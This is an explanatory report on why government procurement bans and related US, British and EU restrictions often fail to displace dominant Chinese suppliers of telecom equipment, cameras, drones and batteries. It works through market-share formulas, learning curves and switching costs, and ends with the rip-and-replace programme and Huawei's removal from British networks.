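# Why government purchasing bans often fail to displace a dominant foreign hardware supplier

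## What are these restrictions, and what would count as success?

A procurement ban stops government bodies, and sometimes their contractors or grant recipients, from buying or using particular products. Since 2018 the United States has aimed such bans, along with several kinds of blacklist, at Chinese makers of telephone network equipment, surveillance cameras, drones and batteries. Officials usually argue that hardware from a firm answerable to Beijing could let the Chinese government watch or disrupt the systems that depend on it. More recently, these restrictions have spread to robots and AI software.

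Many customers in these markets are private, so a supplier can lose every federal buyer and still lead its market. Whether that counts as a failure depends on which rule applied and what its backers wanted.

### Six instruments

The best-known procurement ban is Section 889 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2019. Part A, in force since 13 August 2019, bars federal executive agencies from buying equipment, systems or services that rely on covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component". The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), the clause that applies the law to federal contracts, defines covered equipment. The definition includes all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It includes equipment from the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and from the two-way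 radio maker Hytera, only when it serves public safety, the security of government facilities, the physical surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. Covered hardware that other firms sell under their own brands also counts, as do cameras built around chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, according to the trade publication IPVM's *NDAA Video Surveillance Ban / Blacklists Guide* (2020). Agencies may still buy services that connect to someone else's network, such as roaming, and equipment that can neither route user traffic nor inspect it.

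Part B, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with a firm that uses covered equipment, even if the use has nothing to do with the federal work. On IPVM's reading, a Japanese builder with Hikvision cameras in its Tokyo office can no longer win a State Department contract. The duty applies only to the prime contractor, because the contract clause passes Part A, but not Part B, down to subcontractors. The prime contractor needs to make only a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already holds, without an audit. Section 889 places no duty on a shop, landlord or factory that has no federal contract or grant.

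Grants are the second instrument. Under the eCFR's *Prohibition on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment or services*, a school, church, charity or company that receives a federal grant or loan may not spend that money on covered equipment. Inside Government Contracts' *New Section 889 Restrictions Included in Updated Uniform Guidance Regulations* (2020), a legal commentary from the month the rule took effect, concluded that the restriction does not appear to reach purchases with non-federal funds. On that reading, a town could spend its federal grant on compliant cameras for the police station and use local taxes to buy Hikvision cameras for the swimming pool. The grant rule also has no equivalent of Part B, so an installer that uses Dahua cameras in its own warehouse may still sell compliant ones to a school with a federal grant.

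Section 1260H of the defence act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies operating in the United States and publish their names every year. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) explains that the section attached no immediate penalty to being listed. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Congress later added penalties through other laws that refer to the list. The most important is section 805 of the fiscal 2024 act. Since 30 June 2026, the Defense Department may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or a firm it controls. From 30 June 2027, the department may not buy goods or services that include a listed company's goods or services, even if another firm sells them. Under another law, contractors have been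 barred since January 2026 from using a listed company's AI products in performing a defence contract.

Lawyers disagree about how far down the supply chain the 2027 rule will extend. Crowell & Moring's *DoD is Making its List, and Checking it Twice* treats components as exempt, meaning anything that reaches the government as part of another item, and calls the exception significant. Kobes and colleagues assume that the rule will cover components and leave open only whether it will cover subcomponents. The answer matters a lot to makers of battery cells, which usually arrive inside another company's product. Contractors can ask for a waiver, but the Pentagon's Office of Industrial Base Policy, in *NDAA Section 805 Inquiries*, wants evidence that no mature market offers an alternative, along with a detailed plan for phasing out the listed company.

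In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 names to its blacklist, including the battery makers BYD, CALB and EVE Energy and the robot maker Unitree. That brought the list to 188 companies (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*). A private buyer who sells nothing to the government may still deal with all of them.

The Entity List limits what the firms it names can buy from America, though people often mistake it for a ban on buying from those firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, runs the list. Anyone who wants to send a listed firm the goods, software or technology that its entry covers needs a licence first, including foreign companies passing on items under American export controls. BIS's most common policy is to presume that it will refuse. Its *Entity List FAQs* (2016,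 updated November 2025) state that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the firm and that BIS has no jurisdiction over imports. BIS does warn buyers to be careful, particularly with American-origin goods that may have reached the listed firm unlawfully. So if a camera maker is on the Entity List and no other, a California shop may import its cameras, but an American chip company may need a licence to sell it the processors that go inside them.

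The Covered List comes closest to a ban on the product itself. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telephone services, maintains it under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. Nearly every device that emits radio signals needs an FCC equipment authorization before anyone may import or sell it, and under rules the FCC adopted in November 2022, equipment on the list cannot get one. The rules bind manufacturers, importers and shops, so they also affect customers who have no dealings with the government. But according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), devices authorized before the listing can generally stay on sale, and only a new model or variant needs fresh approval.

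The FCC has closed part of that gap. In June 2026 its Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology (2026) prohibited the import and marketing of older models covered by listings from 2024 or earlier. The prohibition applies to Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera equipment only for the security purposes in Section 889, and the bureaus suspended the part about critical infrastructure until the commission defined the term. The FCC took up that definition in an order later the same year. Existing owners may keep using the equipment.

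Until December 2025, every entry on the Covered List named a firm. Since then, the FCC has also listed whole classes of foreign-made products, regardless of maker. *FCC Covered List*, a guide from the testing laboratory Element, dates the listings to December 2025 for drones, March 2026 for consumer routers, and July 2026 for power inverters and advanced robots. The June prohibition does not cover these classes, so previously authorized models remain on sale. The robot entry reverses the usual pattern by blocking new models for households and businesses while leaving federal purchases alone, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026).

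The sixth instrument, paid removal, deals with equipment already in a network and is known in the industry as rip and replace. The 2019 act set up a programme to reimburse telephone and internet carriers for removing, disposing of and replacing listed equipment. It also barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on such equipment, as CommLawCenter's *FCC Releases List of Communications Equipment and Services Raising National Security Risks* noted when the list first appeared. The FCC requires carriers to remove and replace the listed equipment they have only if they accept reimbursement or draw on the Universal Service Fund, the federal subsidy for phone and internet service.

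### Four aims

Legislators and officials have wanted different things from these rules. The narrowest aim is to remove the supplier's equipment from government systems. Vicky Hartzler, the Missouri congresswoman who introduced the Section 889 ban as an amendment in 2018, promised that it would keep China from creating a video surveillance network "within federal agencies". The fair test of that promise is an inventory of the equipment in federal buildings, regardless of how much the supplier sells to shops and homeowners.

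Cutting the supplier's share of the whole home market is a more ambitious goal. The FCC bureaus had this goal in mind in June 2026, when they reasoned that older models were still widely available in the United States and posed an unacceptable risk whenever anyone imported or marketed them. That argument makes sense only if private networks matter as well as public ones.

Some supporters of these measures want to weaken the firm everywhere it sells. The Entity List suits that purpose, since a company that loses access to American parts and software loses it for its products in every country. But BIS says it lists companies for activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, so anyone who judges the list by a company's worldwide sales is using a standard that BIS has not set for itself.

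The remaining aim is to develop a domestic or allied replacement that can supply the market. The exemption terms for the FCC's newer Covered List entries reflect this aim. A maker of foreign-produced drones, routers, inverters or robots can apply for an exemption, but it has to commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

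A rule can achieve one of these aims without advancing another. Section 889 names five firms. If a contractor replaces its Hikvision cameras with those of a Chinese brand outside the five, the government has removed the supplier it was worried about, but no American or allied manufacturer has gained a sale. Critics who call a purchasing ban a failure are usually thinking of the home market, and Part A alone does not regulate most of that market.

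### Sales, equipment in use, and revenue

Even when everyone agrees on a ban's aim, whether it succeeded can depend on the measure used. A supplier's share of new sales is its part of what people buy in a given year, while its share of the installed base is its part of all the equipment in use, so the two can change at very different speeds.

Even a ban that stops all of a supplier's new sales reduces its share of installed equipment only gradually. Suppose a market has 500 cameras in use, each of which lasts five years, so owners buy 100 replacements a year. One supplier made 80% of the cameras of every age. If a ban ends its sales, its share of new purchases drops to zero at once. Its share of installed cameras falls only as old cameras wear out, a fifth of the original stock each year, so it is 64% after one year, 48% after two and zero after five. In general, if the starting share is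 S and the equipment lasts L years, the share after t years is S × (1 − t/L) until it reaches zero at t = L.

Real equipment does not retire on such a regular schedule. If a random fifth of the cameras fails each year whatever their age, the supplier still has 51% after two years and about 26% after five. If the equipment lasts ten years, its share after two years is 64%. Market growth lowers the share. If the market expands from 500 cameras to 600 over the two years, the supplier's 240 remaining cameras make up 40% of the total.

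The supplier's share of revenue can also differ from its share of unit sales, because some customers pay more than others. Suppose that in the earlier market of 100 sales a year, the supplier sells 70 cameras to private buyers at $200 each and ten to the government at $600, while its rivals sell 20 at $600. The supplier has 80% of unit sales and 62.5% of revenue. A ban then moves the ten government sales to the rivals at the same price. If nothing else changes, two years later the supplier has 70% of unit sales, 44% of revenue and 76% of the installed base. An investor would consider this a heavy loss, but a security official counting devices would see little change.

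The right measure of success depends on the ban's aim. If the aim is to prevent spying, the installed base matters most, because a compromised camera remains a risk until it is unplugged. If the aim is to build up a rival manufacturer, revenue matters more, because it pays for factories and research. New sales give the earliest sign of any effect. All three figures can mislead if they are sorted by brand, because they count relabelled products, which are one firm's hardware sold under another firm's name, towards the wrong company. A ban that pushes customers towards these products can appear to reduce the dominant supplier's share even though customers are still buying its hardware.

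Four markets show these differences. In telephone networks, governments not only refused to buy Huawei and ZTE equipment but also tried to have it removed. Surveillance cameras are the clearest test of Section 889, because the law names the two big Chinese makers and most of the other measures came later. In drones, DJI, which Godoy and Freifeld describe as the world's largest drone maker, faces both a Pentagon contracting ban and a Covered List entry. Batteries test what a purchasing rule can do about a component that the final customer seldom chooses.

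## How much of a market can a government's refusal to buy reach?

A purchasing ban reduces a supplier's sales only to the customers it binds. The supplier's loss therefore depends on those customers' share of all purchases (covered demand) and on the share of covered demand that actually switches to other hardware (the compliance rate).

### The share formula

If the supplier starts with the same share in every group of buyers, its share after the ban is:

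*new share = old share × (1 − the sum, over all groups, of each group's part of demand × its compliance rate)*

In a hypothetical market, one camera maker has 80% of annual sales and federal agencies account for 5% of demand. If the agencies obey the ban completely, the maker's share falls to 80% × (1 − 0.05), or 76%. Without any federal customers, it still sells about three times as much as all its rivals combined.

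Next, legislators extend the ban to purchases made with federal grants, another 10% of demand, and again everyone complies. The sum in the formula rises to 15% and the maker's share falls to 68%. Then they add federal contractors, who buy 20% of the cameras. Only half of those purchases switch, which is plausible when contractors only have to make a reasonable inquiry and nobody audits the answer. The sum therefore rises to 25%, and the maker's share falls to 60%.

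Relabelled products undo part of this. Suppose half of the buyers who think they have switched own the same maker's camera, sold under another firm's brand. Every compliance rate then halves, the sum drops to 12.5%, and the maker supplies 70% of the market, although a count by brand name would still show 60%.

If all three groups, which together make 35% of purchases, complied fully, the maker would still have 52% of the market. Its share would fall below half only if buyers making more than 37.5% of all purchases complied, so a ban limited to these three groups cannot bring it that low.

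A supplier's market share usually varies among groups of buyers. An analysis of US contract data, published on the economics site ProMarket, found that federal agencies are much more restricted than private buyers in where they can source goods. If agencies made 5% of all camera purchases and already bought only 40% of their cameras from the dominant maker, a fully obeyed federal ban would reduce its market share by 2 percentage points (5% × 40%), instead of 4 if they bought 80% from it.

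### Where the displaced sales go

The formula also assumes that rivals produce extra cameras for the government, but they could instead sell it the cameras they used to sell to other buyers. The economists Robert Baldwin and J. David Richardson analysed this possibility in 1972, and Evenett and Hoekman (1999) restate their result in *Government Procurement*. If the government wants less of a product than domestic firms already make at world prices, a ban on buying foreign goods changes neither prices nor imports.

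Suppose 100 cameras are sold in a market, 80 by the dominant maker and 20 by its rivals. Federal agencies buy five, four of them from the dominant maker. After a ban, the agencies buy all five from the rivals, who still have only 20 to sell. That leaves 15 for other buyers, down from 19. The four private buyers who can no longer get a rival's camera buy from the dominant maker instead, so it still sells 80.

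The ban reduces the dominant maker's sales only when the purchases that switch exceed what its rivals already make, which is 20% of the market in this example. If 25% of purchases switch in a market of 100 cameras, the rivals have to make at least five more cameras, and the dominant maker's share falls from 80% to 75%.

| Buyers covered | Purchases that really switch | Share if rivals expand to serve them | Share if rivals mostly redirect existing sales |
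|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 5% | 76% | 80% |
| Plus grant-funded buyers | 15% | 68% | 80% |
| Plus contractors, half complying | 25% | 60% | 75% |
| The same, with relabelling | 12.5% | 70% | 80% |

Shingal (2013), in *"New" econometric evidence for the Baldwin-Richardson (1972)/Miyagiwa (1991) theoretical predictions*, found some support for the Baldwin–Richardson result in purchases by the Japanese and Swiss governments from 1990 to 2003. But the argument requires that buyers regard the products as interchangeable. Some private customers will insist on the rival's camera, and rivals will usually add some output, so most real markets should fall between the last two columns.

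Evenett and Hoekman describe how a ban could enlarge the domestic industry. If government demand exceeds domestic supply, the ban raises prices and profits, which draws in new firms, and their competition eventually brings the price back down to the world level. The industry stays larger even if the government later lifts the ban. This depends on new firms being able to produce as cheaply as established makers, and in electronics they usually start far behind.

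### The cost of being new

Manufacturers' costs fall with practice. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes battery-cell production as a process with hundreds of settings to tune, in which tiny impurities ruin cells. Tesla and Panasonic's factory in Nevada at first scrapped 80–90% of its output and took years to cut that to 15%. Economists summarise such improvement with a learning curve, in which cost per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage, the learning rate, each time a manufacturer doubles the total number of units it has made.

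At a learning rate of 20%, unit cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. An entrant's unit cost divided by its rival's then equals the ratio of the rival's cumulative output to the entrant's, raised to the power 0.32. If the entrant has made 20,000 units and the rival 5 million, the rival has made 250 times as many, or almost eight doublings, and the entrant's unit cost is about six times as high.

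Now the government gives the entrant a protected market of 50,000 units a year, while the rival goes on selling 1 million a year worldwide. After one year the entrant has made 70,000 units and the rival 6 million, and the entrant's unit cost is about four times the rival's. After five years, with 270,000 units against 10 million, it is still about three times the rival's. The gap never closes at these volumes, because the ratio of the rival's cumulative output to the entrant's approaches the ratio of their annual sales, 20 to 1. At that ratio the entrant's unit cost would still be 2.6 times the rival's.

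If the rival's unit cost starts at $500, it falls to $400 in five years, while the entrant's falls from about $3,000 to about $1,300. If both sold at cost, the government would pay roughly $420 million over the five years for 250,000 units that the rival could have supplied for $110 million. Even if the rival would otherwise have made all the protected sales, its unit cost after five years would be less than 1% higher than without the ban.

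These volumes and costs are also illustrative, but the assumed 20% learning rate is close to measured rates in electronics. Irwin and Klenow (1994) found an average of 20% across seven generations of memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992, and Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate around 22% for chipmaking more recently. Our World in Data's *The price of batteries has declined by 97%* reports that the price of lithium-ion cells fell 18.9% with each doubling of the industry's installed capacity.

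The battery figure reflects everything that lowered costs while output grew, including laboratory research and cheaper materials, not just experience. Barwick and colleagues tried to separate these causes using electric vehicle sales in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. In the current version of their paper, they attribute a 9.2% fall in costs per doubling to a firm's own production experience, up from 7.5% in the first version. These lower rates are a better guide to the cost gap between two battery makers, since both can draw on industry-wide progress. At 9.2%, the entrant in the example would start with costs about 2.2 times its rival's and still be at 1.7 times after five years.

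The sixfold figure leaves out what firms learn from one another. Irwin and Klenow found that a chipmaker learned three times as much from one more unit of its own as from one more unit of another firm's. If the entrant could count a third of the rival's 5 million units as its own experience, the starting gap would shrink from six times to about 1.4. The smaller gap depends on knowledge passing between firms. Goldberg and colleagues find strong learning across borders but suspect that it comes from licensing, foreign investment, and customers and suppliers who work with several manufacturers. Firms can cut off those channels. An entrant that a government has chosen to replace a blacklisted company can hire experienced engineers and use the same component makers, but it is unlikely to get that company's help.

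Drone production is similarly lopsided. DJI makes millions of drones a year and Skydio, the largest American manufacturer, makes thousands, according to The Next Web's *The US has banned the world's best drones* (2026). Protected demand also influences what newcomers make. Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Missing Consumer Drone Market* (2025), a think-tank commentary, found many American start-ups pursuing Defense Department orders and virtually none pursuing consumers. The experience a firm gains by building only for soldiers may do little to lower the price of a hobbyist's drone.

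### The supplier's home market

A Chinese supplier that loses American government customers still has a very large market at home, where foreign rivals are in decline. IEEE ComSoc's *China's telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson* reports that China had 4.83 million fifth-generation (5G) mobile base stations in service in November 2025, 579,000 more than in late 2024. The former head of Nokia's mobile networks business put the combined share of Nokia and Ericsson at 3% and expected China to exclude them on national security grounds. Chinese government buyers also favor domestic products, giving them a 20% price advantage from January 2026, according to SESEC's *China to Grant 20% Price Edge for Domestic Goods in Government Procurement*.

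Whatever the US government buys, home sales of that size let a supplier keep lowering its unit costs through production experience and spread the cost of designing new models over many units.

China's battery policy shows that protection can build a competitive industry when it covers enough demand. From 2016 to 2019, China paid its electric vehicle subsidies only for cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers. The rule therefore affected private purchases as well as the government's own much smaller fleet. The Chinese battery makers CATL and BYD grew quickly, and their costs fell faster than those of Japanese and Korean rivals. Outside China, the share of electric models with Chinese batteries rose from almost nothing in 2016 to 11% in 2020, according to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a research brief on the Barwick study from Stanford's SCCEI.

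The policy raised car prices for Chinese consumers, and it worked partly because of its timing. Chinese makers were still early on the learning curve, where it takes few units to double cumulative output. Barwick and colleagues calculate that China would have lost more than it gained if it had started five years later. A government that protects a new manufacturer against an established Chinese one today is in a similar position to that late starter, because the incumbent has already completed its early doublings.

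### Why buyers outside the ban stay put

Price is only part of why customers stay with a dominant supplier. A buyer who changes brands may also need new software, spare parts and training, expenses that economists call switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer explain in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that when products are incompatible, these costs can tie customers, or even whole markets, to early choices.

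Suppose a school has 100 cameras that all connect to one maker's recorder, and it replaces 20 a year at $200 each. A rival's cameras cost the same but need a different recorder and software, which together cost $5,000. Switching would cost the school $9,000 in the first year, compared with $4,000 to stay. Even if the rival gave its cameras away, the school would pay $1,000 more to switch. If the school waited until the whole system wore out, it would need a new recorder anyway, and changing brands could cost almost nothing extra. The rival's best chance to win the school may therefore come only once in a decade.

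Government agencies also find it hard to switch suppliers. Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, found that US agencies were likely to buy computers from a vendor they already used, and that compatibility with the machines they owned also affected their choice. A ban can force an agency to pay for switching, but a private owner has to decide that switching is worth the money.

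Private owners seldom have a reason to replace the supplier's equipment, even if they accept the government's case about the risk. Suppose that replacing a particular camera would cost its owner $200 and spare the country $300 in expected harm from espionage or sabotage. The replacement is worth making for the country, but if only 1% of that harm would fall on the owner, the owner would be spending $200 to avoid $3 in expected harm. A bank or a defence laboratory would calculate differently because it might itself be the target. So would a firm that could lose a federal contract, which is the incentive Part B of Section 889 is meant to create. A corner shop with no government business has neither reason to replace its camera.

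### When government buying did create a market

Public purchasing has launched an electronics industry before. In the early 1960s the integrated circuit, which puts several transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor, was new and expensive. Private firms doubted it. IBM, the largest private customer of every major American semiconductor company in 1960, decided against using integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. As Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, recounts, two government decisions took the chips into large-scale production: NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon did the same for its Minuteman II missile. Her figures, which rest on estimates up to 1964, divide the market between the government and everyone else like this:

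| Year | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) | Private purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

The government bought more every year, but its share of the market fell because private purchases rose from nothing in 1962 to $197 million in 1968. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) gives another series, in which the government's share is lower for 1965, at 55%, and falls to 10% in 1978.

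The learning curve explains much of the growth. Early on, many components cost more than $100, too much for most industrial and consumer products (Electronics World, 1965), but military agencies paid anyway. Mowery cites estimates that production costs for early semiconductors fell 20–30% with each doubling of output, and argues that the military volume brought them low enough to attract commercial customers. The armed forces also bought from young companies and required each supplier to arrange a second source, another American firm able to make an identical part, which spread production know-how through the industry. Mowery suggests that the prospect of large orders worked rather like a prize, and Texas Instruments spent its own money developing a chip to military requirements.

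Besides government purchasing, an antitrust settlement in 1956 made it easier for new firms to start, because it led the telephone company AT&T to license its semiconductor patents cheaply to any firm that wanted them.

The conditions were also very different from those of a modern procurement ban. Covered demand was 100% of the market in 1962, compared with 5% at the start of the camera example. Chip companies competed with circuits that engineers assembled from separate parts, not with a foreign manufacturer that sold the same product and had hundreds of times their experience. Private customers also wanted the new chips because they made equipment smaller and more reliable, so once the price fell, computer makers had reason to buy them regardless of national security. By contrast, a shop that buys a permitted camera instead of a Hikvision one usually pays more for much the same pictures.

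By 1979 the Pentagon no longer dominated the semiconductor market. Military and aerospace buyers accounted for about 10% of US sales, on Slomovic's figures, and commercial chipmakers had lost interest in specialised military orders. The Defense Department responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which paid companies to develop advanced chips for weapons. Mowery reports that officials planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the programme took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and did not meet its objectives. He attributes the failure to the government's small share of a market dominated by commercial products.

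A buyer with a minority share of the market can still affect whether a company makes a product at all. In the 1950s, IBM expected to sell 250 of its model 650 computers, 50 of them to the federal government. Those 50 expected sales helped persuade IBM to go ahead, and it eventually sold 1,800. This is probably the more useful precedent for a ban's backers, but IBM already had factories and a sales force serving business customers, and most start-ups that replace a banned supplier have neither.

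### Signals, discounts and postponed purchases

The share formula assumes that a ban has no effect on buyers it doesn't cover. But a ban may convince private buyers that the hardware is dangerous, or that a stricter rule will soon cut off spare parts and new models. Even a weak reaction matters because these buyers account for so much of demand, 65% in the camera example. If one in ten of them switched, the dominant maker's share would fall from 60% to about 55%, a larger drop than the original federal ban caused.

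It is hard to tell from the historical record how often government purchasing influences private decisions. Mowery suggests that large federal commitments may have encouraged private investment in transistors during the Korean War years. But he was writing about companies deciding what to produce, and a shop owner choosing a camera has much less at stake.

The supplier may also cut prices for private customers to make up for lost government sales. If that raised its share among buyers not covered by the ban from 80% to 85%, it would recover a little over three percentage points of the whole market, most of what it lost when the federal agencies stopped buying.

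Some covered buyers that cannot afford the permitted product may keep their old equipment running and wait. Suppose that in the 60% case, half of the 20 purchases that the ban took from the dominant maker are postponed. The maker still sells 60 cameras, but in a market of 90, so its share of new sales is 67%. The ten agencies, schools and contractors that postponed their purchases also keep using its old cameras.

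## Did the rules remove Huawei and ZTE from telephone networks?

Phone companies, most of them private, buy nearly all telephone network equipment, so a government procurement ban alone would cover almost none of this market. To limit Huawei's and ZTE's sales, governments had to restrict the operators directly, through security laws, subsidy conditions, radio licences and private warnings. The United States used these measures to keep Huawei out of its big networks. Britain is removing Huawei from networks where it was already well established, and European Union countries have disagreed about how far to go.

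In a mobile network, thousands of base stations, called the radio access network, exchange signals with phones. Transport links carry traffic between these stations and the core, the central computers that identify subscribers and route their calls and data. Security officials worry most about the core, but the radio network contains far more equipment and costs more to replace.

### How the United States kept Huawei out

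The largest American carriers never became major Huawei customers. In 2010 Sprint, then the third-largest, dropped Huawei and ZTE from the bidding for a network upgrade after the commerce secretary, Gary Locke, telephoned its chief executive about security. Two years later, after investigating the two companies, the House Intelligence Committee urged American carriers to buy elsewhere. The committee's advice was not binding, but large carriers have good reason to follow such advice because they need radio licences, approval for mergers and often government contracts. When Japan's SoftBank took over Sprint in 2013, it promised the government that by the end of 2016 Sprint would remove the Huawei equipment from the network of Clearwire, a wireless firm Sprint was absorbing.

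All this happened before Section 889. When Congress passed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, most of the Huawei and ZTE equipment left in American mobile networks belonged to small carriers, many of them rural. They had bought it because it was cheap. The act's rip and replace programme gives priority to carriers that had two million customers or fewer when they applied.

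### Rip and replace, from 2020 to 2026

The programme began with too little money. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), Congress appropriated $1.9 billion, or 38% of the $4.98 billion in cost estimates that the FCC approved. The FCC scaled down its payments, and many carriers told it that they could not finish, or in some cases start, the work. In December 2024 Congress let the agency borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the FCC drew the whole sum in March 2025. On 8 May 2025 it made a first payment from the new money to each small carrier still in the programme, which gave them a year to finish.

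Most of the small carriers missed the deadline for removing the listed equipment. By 15 June 2026, five weeks after the deadline, they had certified complete removal for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42%. A year earlier the figure was 34, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Small Carriers Suing for $430 Million in Rip and Replace Money* (2025), so the first year of full funding brought 19 more completions. Approved claims rose by only about $340 million that year, to $1.49 billion, or 30% of the approved costs. Claims lag behind the work because carriers have to submit invoices, and some projects will come in under their estimates. Even so, lack of money can't have been the only obstacle.

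The carriers' own explanations changed as the money arrived. The FCC asks them every 90 days what is holding them up:

| Problem reported | Mid-2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 42% | | |
| Trouble getting replacement equipment | 39% | 17% | 35% |
| Shortage of workers | 8% | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 17% | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and access to sites | | | 11% |

Blank cells mean the FCC's summary gave no percentage for that problem. The problems may have grown less than the last column suggests. Carriers stop reporting once they certify that they have finished, so the 80 updates behind the June figures came disproportionately from those with the hardest jobs.

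On 1 May 2026 the FCC gave 26 companies up to six more months to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment. Half of them cited supply chains and seven cited permits, according to *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Steel, antennas, routers and software were arriving late, and reviews for work on federal and tribal land were slow. One carrier found a migratory bird's nest on a pole. Another, in Alaska, had to send materials by barge and then helicopter because no road reached its sites. Four more companies got extensions on 10 June (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026). One of them, Eltopia Communications, said that slow reimbursement from the FCC was delaying a shipment from Ericsson.

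The FCC told these companies to expect no further extensions. No extension ran longer than six months, so their deadlines should all have passed by about 8 November 2026. In August the agency reminded the extension holders to explain by 28 September how they had dealt with the problems that delayed them and to confirm a finishing date (*Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients*, 2026). The law requires a report to Congress every 180 days. The next is due in mid-December 2026 and should show whether the carriers met these deadlines.

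One large company, Level 3 Communications, has longer, until 27 May 2027, because its year started with its first payment in May 2026. The FCC had turned down the company, which runs long-distance fibre lines, for lack of funds. It then gave Level 3 what remained of the borrowed money, which covers just under 30% of the company's approved costs.

Removal can also leave a carrier without a working network. SI Wireless dismantled 204 cell sites and two mobile switches that used Huawei equipment, then ran out of money to rebuild. In June 2025 it sued the government for more than $156 million in payments, or about $14,000 for each of the roughly 11,000 customers it claims. The FCC had opened an inquiry into whether the company qualified for the programme.

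A certificate also doesn't always prove that the old equipment is gone. A Utah provider admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment and paid $11,000 to settle, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against another recipient, Stealth Communications, for twice refusing to let inspectors in. These sums are small compared with the grants, but a carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation can also have to repay everything it received.

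*US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reports that the FCC's June 2026 prohibition on older models covers Huawei and ZTE equipment. The prohibition also stops carriers from adding to the networks they are supposed to be dismantling. The whole effort has kept Huawei and ZTE from growing in America, but more than six years after Congress passed the act, it had finished well under half of its removal projects, in a market where the two companies had only small customers.

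### Britain: removal by order

Britain is a harder test because most of its mobile networks already used Huawei equipment. BT, the country's largest operator, had been buying from Huawei since 2005. In January 2020 the government decided to bar Huawei from the core of 5G networks and cap its share of 5G radio equipment at 35%. Four months later the United States tightened its export controls on the chips Huawei used. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had overseen inspections of Huawei equipment for years, then advised that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk, because Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips.

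On 14 July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that the year's decisions on Huawei would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Unlike the small American carriers, British operators pay for the work themselves. BT estimated its own cost at about £500 million.

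The 2020 decision was at first only an instruction. A 2021 act gave ministers the power to make it binding, and in October 2022 they ordered 35 operators to comply. The order kept the 2027 deadline and added earlier ones, including the end of 2023 for removing Huawei from the network core. BT missed the 2023 deadline, with a small part of its core traffic still passing through Huawei equipment.

Removing Huawei from the radio network is the larger job, and operators have thirteen months left to finish it. They have already chosen replacement suppliers. BT signed contracts with Nokia and Ericsson within a few months of the 2020 decision. When Vodafone and Three merged their British networks, the new company chose the same two suppliers for a modernisation costing more than £2 billion, according to *Fact-Check*, a research note from Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has long argued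 for excluding Chinese suppliers. Huawei's base stations may not all be gone by the end of 2027, but the company has no prospect of new 5G sales in Britain while the order stands.

The order leaves a good deal of Huawei equipment in place. It covers 5G, so operators can keep base stations that serve only older services until they wear out. In full-fibre broadband, operators had to cut Huawei's share of their access networks to 35%.

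A study commissioned by the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents Chinese companies in Europe, describes the American and British programmes as costly and ineffective. The American record gives some support to this view, while the British record supports it mainly on cost. Britain's rules applied to every large buyer of 5G equipment, and so to close to 100% of demand. The government also announced the final deadline more than seven years ahead, which let operators replace much of the equipment when they were upgrading anyway.

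### Europe's voluntary toolbox

The European Union tried to get a similar result through measures that were not legally binding. On 29 January 2020, its governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the 5G toolbox. It called on each government to assess its suppliers and restrict those it judged high-risk, excluding them from sensitive parts of the network where necessary. The toolbox did not name any company. Governments could also limit Huawei by other means, including procurement rules for defence and security, as an EU diplomat pointed out in Fortune (2020), but those rules apply only to public buyers.

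The European Commission found in June 2023 that 24 of the 27 member states had passed or were preparing laws that would let them restrict suppliers, but only ten had used such powers. Sweden went furthest early on. In 2020 its telecoms regulator required operators to exclude Huawei and ZTE as a condition of the licences in its 5G auction, and gave them until January 2025 to remove existing equipment. The Chinese government had warned of consequences, and in 2021 the Swedish company Ericsson's share of a large Chinese 5G contract fell from about 11% in the previous round to about 2%.

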